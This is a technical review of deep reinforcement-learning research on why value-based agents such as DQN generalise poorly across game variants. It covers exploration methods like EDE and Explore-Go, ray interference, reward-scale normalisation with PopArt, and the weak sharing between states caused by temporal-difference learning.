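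Jiang and colleagues use a simplified version of BigFish to argue that exploration can still help. In the training level, the agent can eat a small fish by swimming up, or another by taking a longer path down and to the right. Swimming up is better, so an agent that explores little learns only that route. In the test level, a big fish is waiting above. An agent that has also learned the longer path soon reaches a position it recognises and can eat the fish on the right.

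In the real game, positions rarely match exactly, so the argument depends on the network giving similar positions similar internal features, so that what it learned about one carries over to the other. The table cannot show whether the network does this.

### Predicting a distribution of returns

On Procgen, an agent cannot count how often it has seen a screen, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. EDE (Exploration via Distributional Ensemble) uses the disagreement between several value estimates instead of a count.

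The agent builds on QR-DQN, which predicts 200 quantiles of the return for each action, where a DQN predicts one average. A quantile is a level that a given share of the returns fall below, so the 0.9 quantile is higher than nine returns in ten. The network learns this quantile from an error of 0.9 when its estimate is 1 point too low and 0.1 when it is 1 point too high. The estimate therefore settles where about a tenth of the returns lie above it.

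The agent bootstraps its targets as a DQN does. It finds the next action whose quantiles have the highest average, multiplies each of those quantiles by the discount factor and adds the reward. An action's Q-value is the average of its 200 quantiles, so the agent can still rank actions in the usual way.

### Five heads and two kinds of uncertainty

EDE has one image-processing network, the same IMPALA design that the other Procgen agents use, followed by five sets of output layers called heads. Each head predicts all 200 quantiles for all 15 actions. The heads begin with different random weights and train on different random batches from the replay buffer, so they should end up agreeing where the agent has plenty of data and are more likely to differ where it has little.

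At each update, EDE picks one head at random to train the shared image layers, because those layers would learn much faster than the heads if all five trained them. In a small test on seven games, letting every head train the shared layers lowered the scores.

A wide spread of predictions can have two causes. One is epistemic uncertainty, where the agent has too little data and further play would fix the problem. The other is aleatoric uncertainty, where the returns themselves differ, for example because two levels of Ninja look the same at the start but have different lengths. More visits do not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent with a bonus for both kinds would keep going back to situations it can never predict well.

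Having both heads and quantiles allows EDE to separate them:

epistemic variance = average, over the quantiles, of the variance between heads

aleatoric variance = variance, over the quantiles, of the average across heads

The simplest example has two heads and two quantiles, a low one and a high one.

| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Q-value | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
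| A | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 and 6 | 8 and 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

For action A, all the heads make the same prediction, that the return may be 6 or 8, so trying it again would teach the agent nothing. For action B, each head predicts a single return with confidence, but the predictions differ, and more data would show which head is closer. The Q-value and the total variance are the same for both actions, so only the epistemic part of the variance shows that B is the one worth trying.

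### A different bonus for each worker

EDE chooses the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + φ × σ(s, a)

where σ is the square root of the epistemic variance and φ sets the strength of the bonus. Sixty-four copies of the agent, called workers, play at once with the same weights, but each has its own φ. The strengths run from about 18 down to about 0.5.

Suppose one action has a Q-value of 5.0 and a σ of 0.01, and another has a Q-value of 4.7 and a σ of 0.05. The most exploratory worker scores them at 5.18 and 5.60 and takes the second, while the least exploratory worker scores them at about 5.01 and 4.73 and takes the first. Both moves go into the same replay buffer and train the same network.

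Jiang and colleagues added the range of bonus strengths because a network can lose what it learned about situations it no longer sees. The replay buffer holds only the last million of 25 million moves, so everything from early exploration is gone well before training ends. Workers with strong bonuses keep supplying unusual situations after the agent has learned to play its training levels. The plain DQN and QR-DQN, by contrast, cut their share of random moves to about 15 per cent within the first 1.7 million steps and then to 10 per cent, where it stayed.

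### Results on Procgen

On unseen levels, EDE's median normalised score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. On individual games, EDE did better than QR-DQN or about as well. It also beat PPO and IDAAC on both measures, although its mean score was only competitive with IDAAC's.

These averages combine very different results from individual games. Jiang and colleagues compare EDE with PPO and six agents based on it. EDE had the highest average score on unseen levels in four games, BigFish, StarPilot, CaveFlyer and Dodgeball, and the lowest in eight. Among those eight, the margins were within the noise in FruitBot, Plunder and Jumper, but not in CoinRun, where EDE scored 6.7 and the others scored between 8.6 and 9.4. The remaining four are Chaser, Maze, Heist and Miner, the games where value-based agents generally do poorly.

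Jiang and colleagues chose EDE's settings from 48 combinations using only BigFish, which is also one of the games where EDE does best. They later varied the settings that control the range of bonuses in four other games and found little difference, so tuning probably does not explain the gain over QR-DQN.

The method is slower than QR-DQN, taking 0.34 seconds per update with five heads compared with 0.14. With three heads, an update takes 0.23 seconds, and the method performed about as well as with five on eight games, though that test used a single run of each.

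### Which parts of EDE help

QR-DQN improved with the uncertainty bonus at a single strength, and also when ε varied between workers without the bonus. The bonus helped more, and the full EDE did better than either.

The bonus hurt performance without the quantiles. A DQN with several heads and a bonus for their disagreement did worse than a DQN with ε-greedy exploration. So did bootstrapped DQN, which picks one head at random and follows it for a whole episode. Both methods had been competitive on Atari. A DQN head predicts only an average return, so it cannot show whether returns vary between levels, and Jiang and colleagues argue that disagreement between such heads mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In a more direct test, they gave QR-DQN a bonus for total uncertainty. It scored much lower on both training and unseen levels than with a bonus for epistemic uncertainty alone.

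Without any bonus, quantiles gave only a modest gain over DQN. Other exploration methods also helped less than EDE's. Repeating each random action for a random number of steps, which makes it easier to travel far from the usual route, barely improved QR-DQN. Noisy networks, one of Rainbow's six techniques, did best among the alternatives but stayed well behind EDE. Jiang and colleagues suggest that methods work better across many levels when their exploration depends on what the agent has already learned.

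### Crafter

Jiang and colleagues also tried EDE in Crafter, an open-world survival game that generates a new world for every episode. They replaced the exploration method of an existing Rainbow agent. Only one copy of the game runs at a time, so there are no parallel workers to give different bonuses. Instead, the agent draws a random value for each action, centred on the action's Q-value and spread in proportion to its epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest value.

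After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7 per cent averaged over ten runs, compared with 4.3 for Rainbow and 4.6 for PPO. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game, scored 10.0, and an agent with a specialised network about a hundred times larger scored 12.1.

The paper describes exploration as the only change to Rainbow, but its appendix also lists replacing the fixed-range distribution with quantiles, doubling the batch size and removing prioritised replay. Exploration may still explain most of the gain, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. Every Crafter episode takes place in a new world, so the benchmark also measures how well an agent learns many variants at once, though it has no separate test on unseen ones.

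### Better training or better generalisation?

A higher score on unseen levels can come from learning the training levels better. Jiang and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and point out that the agent with the bonus learned faster on the grid even from the training corner. Both explanations can be true together. The training scores help to separate them:

| Game | EDE, training | EDE, unseen | IDAAC, training | IDAAC, unseen |
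|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 15.9 | 13.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| CaveFlyer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| StarPilot | 46.9 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 37.0 |
| Climber | 10.0 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| Jumper | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Ninja | 9.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 6.8 |

In the first three games, EDE does better than IDAAC on unseen levels but also learns the training levels much better. In the last three, the two agents do about equally well in training, and EDE does worse on unseen levels. If exploration mainly taught knowledge that carries over to new levels, EDE should have the advantage in those games too. The comparison is imperfect because IDAAC also benefits from separate policy and value networks and from settings tuned for each game. QR-DQN's training scores would be a fairer control, but the paper does not list them by game.

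Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects more cleanly. They trained a DQN for 500,000 steps on 40 set-ups of a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, where the agent has to find a goal. They varied only the number of steps ε took to fall from 1 to 0.01, between 50,000 and 500,000. The replay buffer was large enough to keep every move.

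Longer exploration left the training score mostly unchanged but raised the score from new starting places in the same rooms. It also raised the score when the doorways were in places the agent could not have seen during training. Each result is an average over 100 runs, so this is good evidence that exploration can improve generalisation without improving the training score.

When training continued to a million steps, the test scores began to fall after exploration ended, much as they did in Freeway. By then, an increasing share of the stored moves came from the agent's usual routes. Sampling each state-action pair equally often, however many copies of it were in the buffer, prevented the decline. The agent trained this way did better on every measure except its training score.

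To find which part of the network was responsible, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and the layer after them, then trained a single new output layer on data from the best routes only. The networks trained with more exploration still generalised better, so the extra exploration had improved the features in the frozen layers. Jiang and colleagues stress benefits that do not depend on features, and the table shows these, but features accounted for most of the difference in this experiment.

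### Exploring without learning wrong values

Exploration can also make a DQN's Q-values less accurate. When an exploring agent enters an unfamiliar state, the target for that move depends on the estimated values of the next actions, which it may never have tried, so the network trains towards its own untested estimates. In the later study, Weltevrede and colleagues showed this by adding a small share of random moves to a DQN's replay buffer in a larger four-room grid. Training scores stayed the same and scores on new rooms rose slightly, but the Q-values became less accurate on average across the training rooms.

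Their remedy, Explore-Go, starts each training episode with pure exploration that ignores the reward, lasting up to 50 moves in this grid. The agent then plays normally from wherever it has ended up. It trains only on this second part, where following its own policy to the goal gives it more accurate targets. The exploration moves still count towards the total number of steps, so Explore-Go trains on less data than an ordinary DQN.

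The researchers compared Explore-Go with a DQN that used EDE's range of bonus strengths but replaced EDE's five heads with counts. Both trained on 200 layouts for 8 million steps and were tested on layouts with new doorways. The agent with the range of bonuses explored more of the possible states and moves than Explore-Go, but its values were less accurate and it generalised worse. A DQN with one large bonus also explored widely and did worse. Adding the discarded exploration moves back into the buffer made Explore-Go's values less accurate and lowered its scores on new layouts.

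Weltevrede and colleagues caution that this does not prove a trade-off between exploring widely and learning accurate values. The agents differ in several ways at once, and the experiment did not include the full EDE. Most of their tests also involve reaching a target, which suits a method built around new starting points.

Another possibility is that value-based agents already have some protection. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how agents overfit to the routes they prefer and get lost when something takes them off those routes. Agents that train only on their latest play are especially prone to this, whereas a value-based agent's replay buffer keeps data from earlier policies. The Amidar DQN had a replay buffer and still learned little beyond one route, so the protection can be weak.

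*Explore-Go* combined the method with PPO on Procgen and found no significant difference on unseen levels in 11 of the 16 games. The method may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and it may have hurt slightly in Chaser and Ninja. In those first three games, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can reach varied situations without travelling far. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent did not travel well in the other games, in which case it would have reached too few varied situations for the method to help.

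Exploring during the test carries a different risk. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* warns that one wrong move can be disastrous in some settings, so an agent should limit how much it explores there. EDE's exploration during training was most useful in Dodgeball, a game where the same paper reports low scores for every method its researchers knew. None of the seven PPO-based agents scored above 4.2 on Dodgeball's unseen levels.

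## Reward interference: when progress on one variant slows another

Better exploration gives an agent more rewards to learn from, but one network still has to learn from all of them. An update that improves play on one variant changes weights that the other variants also use, so it can slow or undo learning on them. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with level numbers did not rule this out.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) explains how such conflicts can stall an agent for long periods. It treats the agent's score as a sum of parts, J = J₁ + J₂ + …, where a part might be a level, an opponent or a skill. A long stall requires that the parts push the shared weights in conflicting directions and that the agent learns faster about a part the better it already does on it. The second condition is common in reinforcement learning because an agent that plays badly collects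 little useful data.

### Two situations and two buttons

Their smallest example is a game that lasts one move. The agent is in one of two situations and presses one of two buttons. Button 1 pays a point in situation 1, button 2 pays a point in situation 2, and the other two combinations pay nothing. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of pressing the right button in each situation. They depend on three weights:

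J₁ = S(θ₁ + θ₃)  and  J₂ = S(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here S(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. θ₁ affects only situation 1 and θ₂ affects only situation 2, but θ₃ is a general preference for button 1, which helps in situation 1 and hurts in situation 2.

The agent learns with a simple policy gradient from its own button presses. The gradients, listed in the order θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, are

∇J₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) × (1, 0, 1)  and  ∇J₂ = J₂(1 − J₂) × (0, 1, −1)

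The cosine of the angle between them is always −½, so the two parts always conflict. The factor J₁(1 − J₁) supplies the second condition. It is close to zero when J₁ is, because an agent that almost never presses the right button almost never gets a reward. If the agent follows the sum of the two gradients in very small steps, J₁ changes at the rate

2 [J₁(1 − J₁)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) × J₂(1 − J₂)

and J₂ at the same rate with the subscripts swapped. The first term is the agent's own progress in that situation, and the second is the damage from learning in the other one.

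Suppose the agent starts with J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3. The two products are 0.09 and 0.21, so J₁ changes at 0.0162 − 0.0189 = −0.0027 and J₂ at 0.0882 − 0.0189 = 0.0693. The agent is improving in situation 2 and getting worse in situation 1. Following the equations from there gives this path:

| Point on the path | J₁ | J₂ | Rate of change of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.067 |
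| First period of fast learning | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| J₁ at its lowest | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.023 |
| Slowest point | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.011 |
| Second period of fast learning | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.098 |

Schaul and colleagues describe the first part of this path as winner-take-all, since performance in one situation improves while the other stalls or declines. The agent starts to recover in situation 1 only when it has nearly mastered situation 2 and the gradient from situation 2 has faded. By then J₁ is below its starting value, so learning goes through a very slow stretch, the plateau.

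The plateau is worse when the learning path is more uneven. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, the total improves about 600 times more slowly than at J₁ = J₂ = 0.5, although the total score is the same. If both probabilities start close to zero, about 59 per cent of starting points lead straight into winner-take-all learning. With eight situations and eight buttons, the agent typically learned a few situations together and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted far longer than the one before, possibly because the others had been pushing down the situations learned last for the longest time.

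### What removes the plateau

The plateau disappears if either condition is removed. With separate networks, or a table in which the two situations share no weights, learning in one situation no longer harms the other. Supervised learning, which tells the agent the right button every time, also removes the plateau, even though the gradients conflict exactly as much as before. With supervised learning from the same starting point, J₁ would rise at a rate of 0.099 and J₂ at 0.105.

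Off-policy learning from random button presses also worked, because the data no longer depended on how well the agent played. Even a mixture with only 10 per cent random presses keeps learning from stopping when the agent plays badly. Researchers usually expect off-policy learning to cause trouble, and Schaul and colleagues write that its benefit here surprised some of them.

This might suggest that a DQN has some protection, since it learns off-policy from a replay buffer and sometimes acts at random. But they did not test a value-based agent. They also suggest that bootstrapping may create its own dependence, because values improve faster where the next state's estimates are already accurate.

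Random moves are also much more useful in the button game than in most video games. A random press earns a point half the time, while an agent moving at random in Freeway's heavy traffic almost never crosses the road. A DQN in a game like that collects useful data only once it can play a little, so the second condition may still hold.

DQN-style agents sometimes stop improving for long periods on Atari games. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this happens when an agent is learning several skills that interfere with each other, such as collecting pellets, avoiding ghosts and eating ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. They did not test this, and they point out that some agents trained on many tasks at once show no visible plateaus. However, averaging many runs smooths plateaus out, so they are easy to miss. An average over 200 Procgen levels could also hide them.

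### Large returns and small ones

Variants can also interfere because their rewards differ in size. Suppose a network learns two variants, one with returns near 1 and one with returns near 100, and its predictions for both are 10 per cent too high. The errors are 0.1 and 10, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 100, and the second variant contributes 10,000 times as much to the loss.

When one variant's errors are 100 times larger than another's, its gradients at the network's output are also 100 times larger, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that the ratio can be larger in earlier layers. Training multiplies the error by the last layer's weights before it adjusts the earlier layers, and those weights are larger when the targets are larger. The ratio in the shared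 layers can therefore reach 10,000 to 1 if each variant has its own output weights, but it stays near 100 to 1 if the variants share them. In both cases the network mostly learns features for the variant with the larger returns.

The 2015 version of DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, and clipped the TD errors in the same way, which let one step size work across many games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that clipping also stops the agent from telling large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but with clipping it counts the same as a pellet, so the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

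Clipping also doesn't make returns equal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that gets a reward of 1 every ten moves has an average value of about 10, while one that gets it every hundred moves has an average value of about 1. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) make this point in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, and add that returns also depend on how well the agent currently plays, so nobody can choose the right scale in advance.

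### PopArt

PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, rescales the training targets instead of the rewards. It keeps a running average μ of the targets G and a running average ν of their squares:

μ ← (1 − β) μ + β G  and  ν ← (1 − β) ν + β G²

The spread of the targets is σ = √(ν − μ²), and β is a small step size. The network trains on (G − μ) ÷ σ, so its targets have an average near 0 and a spread near 1. Its real prediction is

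value = σ (w · h + b) + μ

where h is the activity that feeds the last layer, and w and b are that layer's weights.

There is a catch, because changing μ and σ would change every prediction the network makes, including the correct ones. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the new weights are

w′ = (σ ÷ σ′) w  and  b′ = (σ b + μ − μ′) ÷ σ′

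Suppose μ = 10, σ = 5, w · h = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The prediction is 5 × 0.4 + 10 = 12. If the statistics change to μ′ = 20 and σ′ = 10, then w′ · h is 0.15 and b′ is −0.95, so the prediction is 10 × (−0.8) + 20, which is still 12.

In the earlier example, if each variant has its own statistics and the spreads are 0.5 and 50, the errors of 0.1 and 10 both become 0.2. The two variants then have equal influence at the output.

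van Hasselt and colleagues tested PopArt on a DQN with double Q-learning, training a separate network on each of 57 Atari games. Without clipping, typical gradient sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude across the games. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and PopArt without clipping to less than two. The median score was almost the same as with clipping, but individual games changed a lot. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, the agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership, which moved it on to the next level, and scored less than the clipped agent that shot at everything.

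Hessel and colleagues then trained a single network on all 57 games. They used IMPALA, the actor-critic method that Taiga and colleagues later used for pretraining on variants of one game, and gave each game its own statistics and value output. The scores below are percentages of human performance. The Atari score is the median, and the score for DeepMind Lab, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, is a capped mean.

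| Agent | Atari, clipped rewards | Atari, true rewards | DeepMind Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7 | 0.3 | 60.6 |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7 | 107.0 | 73.5 |

With true rewards, plain IMPALA learned nothing on at least half of the Atari games. An agent with the extra value outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so those outputs did not produce the normalised agent's gain. The average target varied widely between games, rising above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling.

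Separate value outputs for each variant are harder to use in a DQN. IMPALA's policy chooses actions without them, but a DQN chooses actions from its value outputs, so it would need a way to select the right one for the current variant. An unseen variant would have no output of its own.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) describes an alternative for value-based agents that needs no separate statistics. It compresses values with a function that grows roughly like a square root, so returns of 1 and 100 become about 0.4 and 10. PopArt did significantly worse in the paper's tests, possibly because the training data contained highly rewarding states from the beginning, before PopArt's running averages had adapted. By 2021, compression had become the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*.

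### One large value network for many tasks

Recent work has had more success with a single value network, mostly in simulated robotics. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained agents with up to a billion weights in their value networks. Their method, BRC, uses a much larger value network, with residual connections and normalised layers to keep it stable. The network also receives a task embedding, a learned list of 32 numbers that identifies the task. Like Rainbow, BRC predicts the probability of each possible return, and it trains with cross-entropy instead of squared error.

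Cross-entropy limits the effect of reward size because its gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, a difference that always lies between −1 and 1. Like Rainbow, BRC predicts returns within a fixed range, so it also divides each task's rewards by the largest return seen so far in that task.

The researchers tested agents on 283 tasks, using the same settings for all agents of each type. One BRC agent trained on 20 simulated humanoid robot tasks needed half as much data per task as the best agents trained on one task each, and 40 times fewer updates in total. To find out which change mattered most, the researchers tried every combination of the changes on nine humanoid tasks. The larger value network accounted for about 60 per cent of the improvement.

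The share of conflicting gradients fell as the network grew, which is surprising for the interference account because the larger network has no special mechanism for separating tasks. Agents trained on a single task stopped improving at about 64 million weights, while agents trained on several were still improving beyond 250 million. Ordinary networks without the normalised layers got worse as they grew, so size alone was not enough.

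In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent does not need so many weights. Their agent, EZ-M, has 16 million and plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. They argue that two tasks may need opposite moves in the same position, but each move has the same result in both, so training the model on both tasks creates no conflict. After a million steps, EZ-M scored higher on average than BRC on a set of 14 humanoid tasks. The gradients for walking and running were also more alike in EZ-M than in BRC.

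The proof that planning agents need less data as tasks are added assumes that agents without a model suffer the worst possible interference. BRC, which has no model, does not fit that assumption well. Nauman and colleagues found that it improved on three humanoid tasks when they added three and then six others to its training.

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) train MR.Q, an agent that does not plan but learns internal features that predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode will end. On 200 tasks, it learned faster than Newt, a large agent that plans with a model of the world, though both ended with similar scores. On 28 unseen tasks, Newt scored 0.09 before any further training, while MR.Q scored 0.13 and later reached 0.62 with practice.

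Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that good features matter more than planning, but their main control removed both the prediction training and the whole network that computes the features, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed. That simpler agent also matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks they used to compare the two, which suggests that Newt was not a very demanding baseline with this little data.

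### How far this applies to variants of one task

Differences in reward size are probably a minor problem for variants. Levels of a Procgen game share the same reward rules. On the Space Invaders variants that change one feature, Rusu and colleagues' agents trained from scratch scored between 838 and 2,250, less than a threefold range. By comparison, the average targets of Crazy Climber and Bowling differ more than a hundredfold. Normalisation may still help when an agent plays some variants well and others badly, because the variants it plays badly produce small returns and so have little influence on the shared weights.

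Conflicting actions should also be less common. A humanoid that has to walk in one task and sit in another needs to know which task it is in, because the same posture calls for different movements. In Procgen the goal stays the same, and the screen usually shows enough to choose a good move. This may be why the task embedding helped BRC, while the level numbers did not help Jiang and colleagues' DQN. Liu and colleagues' argument for a shared model is also weaker here, because it assumes that tasks have the same dynamics and different goals, whereas variants can have the same goal and different dynamics.

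In BRC's closest test to a family of variants, a simulated hand learned to manipulate 85 objects and then had to handle 29 new ones. The agent's weights were frozen, and it used about 300 moves of practice only to pick the best of the embeddings it had already learned. It then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that one value network can support good performance across many variants, but the agent also had a separate policy network.

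There is little evidence of reward interference in DQN itself. BRC's Atari agent is a descendant of DQN, but it trained on 26 different games, and the button game has no values to learn. None of these studies trained a DQN on variants of one game and tracked its progress on each variant separately. A DQN's success on single Procgen levels is consistent with interference, but it may also succeed because memorising one level is easier than learning 200.

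Schaul and colleagues describe a test for interference that trains a separate network on each part of the task, using the same fixed data. If separate networks learned Miner levels from data on which a shared DQN of the same size failed, interference would be the likely cause. If they failed too, the cause would more likely be the data or the learning rule.

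## Temporal-difference updates and weak generalisation between states

A Q-network can generalise only if what it learns in one state affects its estimates for others. This sharing can also do harm, as in ray interference, where learning in one situation interferes with learning in another. Some researchers suspect that TD learning weakens the sharing, so that the network behaves more like a table with a separate entry for each state. If so, the learning rule itself partly explains the poor generalisation.

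### The inner product of two gradients

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. The gradient interference between two states u and v is the inner product of their loss gradients, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results:

ρ(u, v) = ∇J(u) · ∇J(v)

A small training step on u also reduces the error at v if ρ is positive, but increases it if ρ is negative.

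Suppose a value function is V(s) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features of the state. State A has features (1, 2) and state B has (1, 1). With weights θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, the function predicts 2 for A and 1 for B, while their targets are 3 and 1.5. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the error times the features, so A's is −1 × (1, 2) and B's is −0.5 × (1, 1). Their inner product is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 on A changes the weights to 0.1 and 1.2, which moves B's prediction from 1 to 1.3, closer to its target. If B's target were 0.5 instead, the inner product would be −1.5 and the same step would move B's prediction further from its target.

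The calculation has two parts:

ρ = (error at A × error at B) × (features of A · features of B)

The second bracket is 3 here and measures how strongly the two states share weights. The first bracket determines whether the sharing helps or harms. In a table, A would have the features (1, 0) and B would have (0, 1), so they would share no weights. For a neural network, the gradients of its outputs take the place of the features.

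### Fixed targets and moving ones

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, compared how different training methods affect sharing. They turned two sets of labelled images, one of house numbers and one of everyday objects, into a game. The agent starts with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image. It can move the window to reveal more of the image or guess the label, and the episode ends after a correct guess or 20 steps. They trained agents with double Q-learning and with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, and trained ordinary classifiers on the same images. The training sets ranged from 20 to 50,000 images.

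Weaker sharing was associated with a smaller generalisation gap in the classifiers but, given enough data, with a larger gap in the Q-learning agents, as one would expect from networks that memorise. The policy-gradient agents mostly showed no strong relationship between the two at a given training-set size.

The result for Q-learning is clear only among networks trained on the same number of images. Across all training-set sizes, the correlation was still negative but too weak to show a clear trend, and training-set size accounted for almost all of the variation in the gap. Networks trained to predict numbers in supervised tasks also had a weak negative correlation overall, so part of the pattern may come from predicting numbers instead of labels.

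Their Atari experiment isolates the learning rule better. They stored play from a trained Rainbow agent on Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest, then trained new networks on it with different targets. After updating a network on one screen, they measured the change in error on screens up to 30 steps earlier or later. With fixed targets, such as the returns the agent actually earned, the error usually fell on screens within about ten steps. With Q-learning targets, the improvement was less than a tenth as large and faded faster. With some optimisers, including the RMSProp used for the original DQN, the error on neighbouring screens rose slightly.

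One of the fixed targets was the reward plus the discounted value of the next screen, as estimated by the finished Rainbow agent. This target has the same form as a Q-learning target, yet it gave nearly the same results as copying the finished agent's Q-values directly. The weak generalisation therefore probably comes from the network learning from its own changing estimates, not from the form of the Bellman equation.

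### When neighbouring errors disagree

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how bootstrapping could spoil sharing with two sequences of predictions for six consecutive screens, with no rewards and no discounting:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6  and  1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2

Each prediction's target is the next prediction, so every error has a size of 1 in both sequences. In the first sequence, every prediction is too low, and raising one helps the others. In the second, the predictions alternate between too high and too low, so an update that moves them all in the same direction helps only half of them.

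In Ms. Pac-Man, networks performed much worse when they had strong sharing and their errors often changed sign between neighbouring screens. A much smaller learning rate reduced the harm but required many more updates.

Bengio and colleagues also trained networks with TD(λ), which mixes bootstrapped targets with rewards from further ahead. As λ approached 1 and the targets depended less on the network's own estimates, the gradients for neighbouring screens became more similar. The experiment covered only Ms. Pac-Man and did not test the networks on a changed version of the game.

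### Why the jagged parts come first

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical reason for weak sharing. They call a value function smooth if the value of a state is close to the expected value of the next. Any value function can be split into patterns, some smooth and others that jump between consecutive states. For a fixed policy and a table of values, and under certain assumptions about how states follow one another, the error in each pattern after training for time t is

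starting error × exp(−t (1 − γk))

Here k is 1 for a pattern that is the same everywhere and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With γ = 0.9, the error in the flipping pattern shrinks at a rate of 1.9, and the error in the constant pattern at a rate of 0.1. If the agent learns from complete returns, both shrink at a rate of 1.

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two squares and earns 2 points each time it leaves the first. The table compares the true values with estimates that started at 0, after ten rounds of updates to both squares with a step size of 0.1:

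| | First square | Second square |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10.53 | 9.47 |
| Learned from TD targets | 1.42 | 0.49 |
| Learned from complete returns | 6.86 | 6.17 |

The difference between the TD estimates for the two squares is already most of the true difference, but the average of the estimates is less than a tenth of the true average. The estimate for the first square is almost three times that for the second, although the true values differ by only about 11 per cent.

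Lyle and colleagues argue that when training targets differ sharply between screens that look alike, a network learns to update its predictions for those screens separately, and that it keeps doing so after the targets become smoother. In one test, they trained networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function. The networks predicted badly at states between those they had trained on.

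The argument is less certain for neural networks than for tables. Part of it assumes that a network has a fixed similarity between each pair of states. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that such analyses normally rest on assumptions that do not match how agents train, such as updating on the full dataset each time instead of on small batches.

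### Measuring how separately a network learns

Lyle and colleagues tested the idea on trained agents with a measure called update rank. They took a sample of stored moves, applied a training update for one of them, and recorded how the predictions for all the sampled states changed. Repeating this for every move gave a grid of numbers, and the update rank is roughly the number of independent patterns in it. A table of 100 separate states would have a rank of 100, because each update changes only the entry for its own state. A network with a single weight would have a rank of 1.

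DQNs trained on Atari started with a low update rank. The rank rose sharply within about 5 million frames in games with frequent rewards but stayed low when there were no rewards to learn from, as the theory predicts. C51 gave similar results.

On Procgen, Lyle and colleagues trained PPO and DAAC on ten levels of each game. Early in training, DAAC's value network, which learns only from value targets, had the highest update rank and the policy networks had the lowest, though in some games the policy networks later overtook it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recorded the size of each policy change but not its direction, and discarding the direction can lower the rank. They did not measure a DQN on Procgen.

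Weak sharing may also keep a Q-network stable. In a small simulation, Lyle and colleagues arranged 50 states in a circle and trained a simple value function on 40 of them. With strong sharing between states and a discount factor of 0.99, TD learning diverged, though learning from complete returns did not. With very weak sharing, TD learning was stable and fitted the training states, but the value function predicted zero for the other ten.

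### Copying the finished policy

If the early targets cause the weak generalisation, a new network that is never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one.

The researchers first copied DQNs on four Atari games, either by matching the Q-values of every action or by predicting which action the DQN would take. Both kinds of copy changed their actions less often than the original when the screen was noisy or blended with another screen. Copies that predicted the action were the most robust, and in three of the four games they scored about as well as the original. In a further test, copying only the advantages gave a much lower update rank than copying the full Q-values, and the copy still scored highly. This fits DAAC's use of advantages in place of values.

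For Procgen, Lyle and colleagues trained new networks on stored play to match the action probabilities of PPO agents that had trained on ten levels. They then tested the new networks on unseen levels. The new networks did significantly better than the originals in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, and the generalisation gap was no worse in the other games. They note that the benefit depended heavily on the game.

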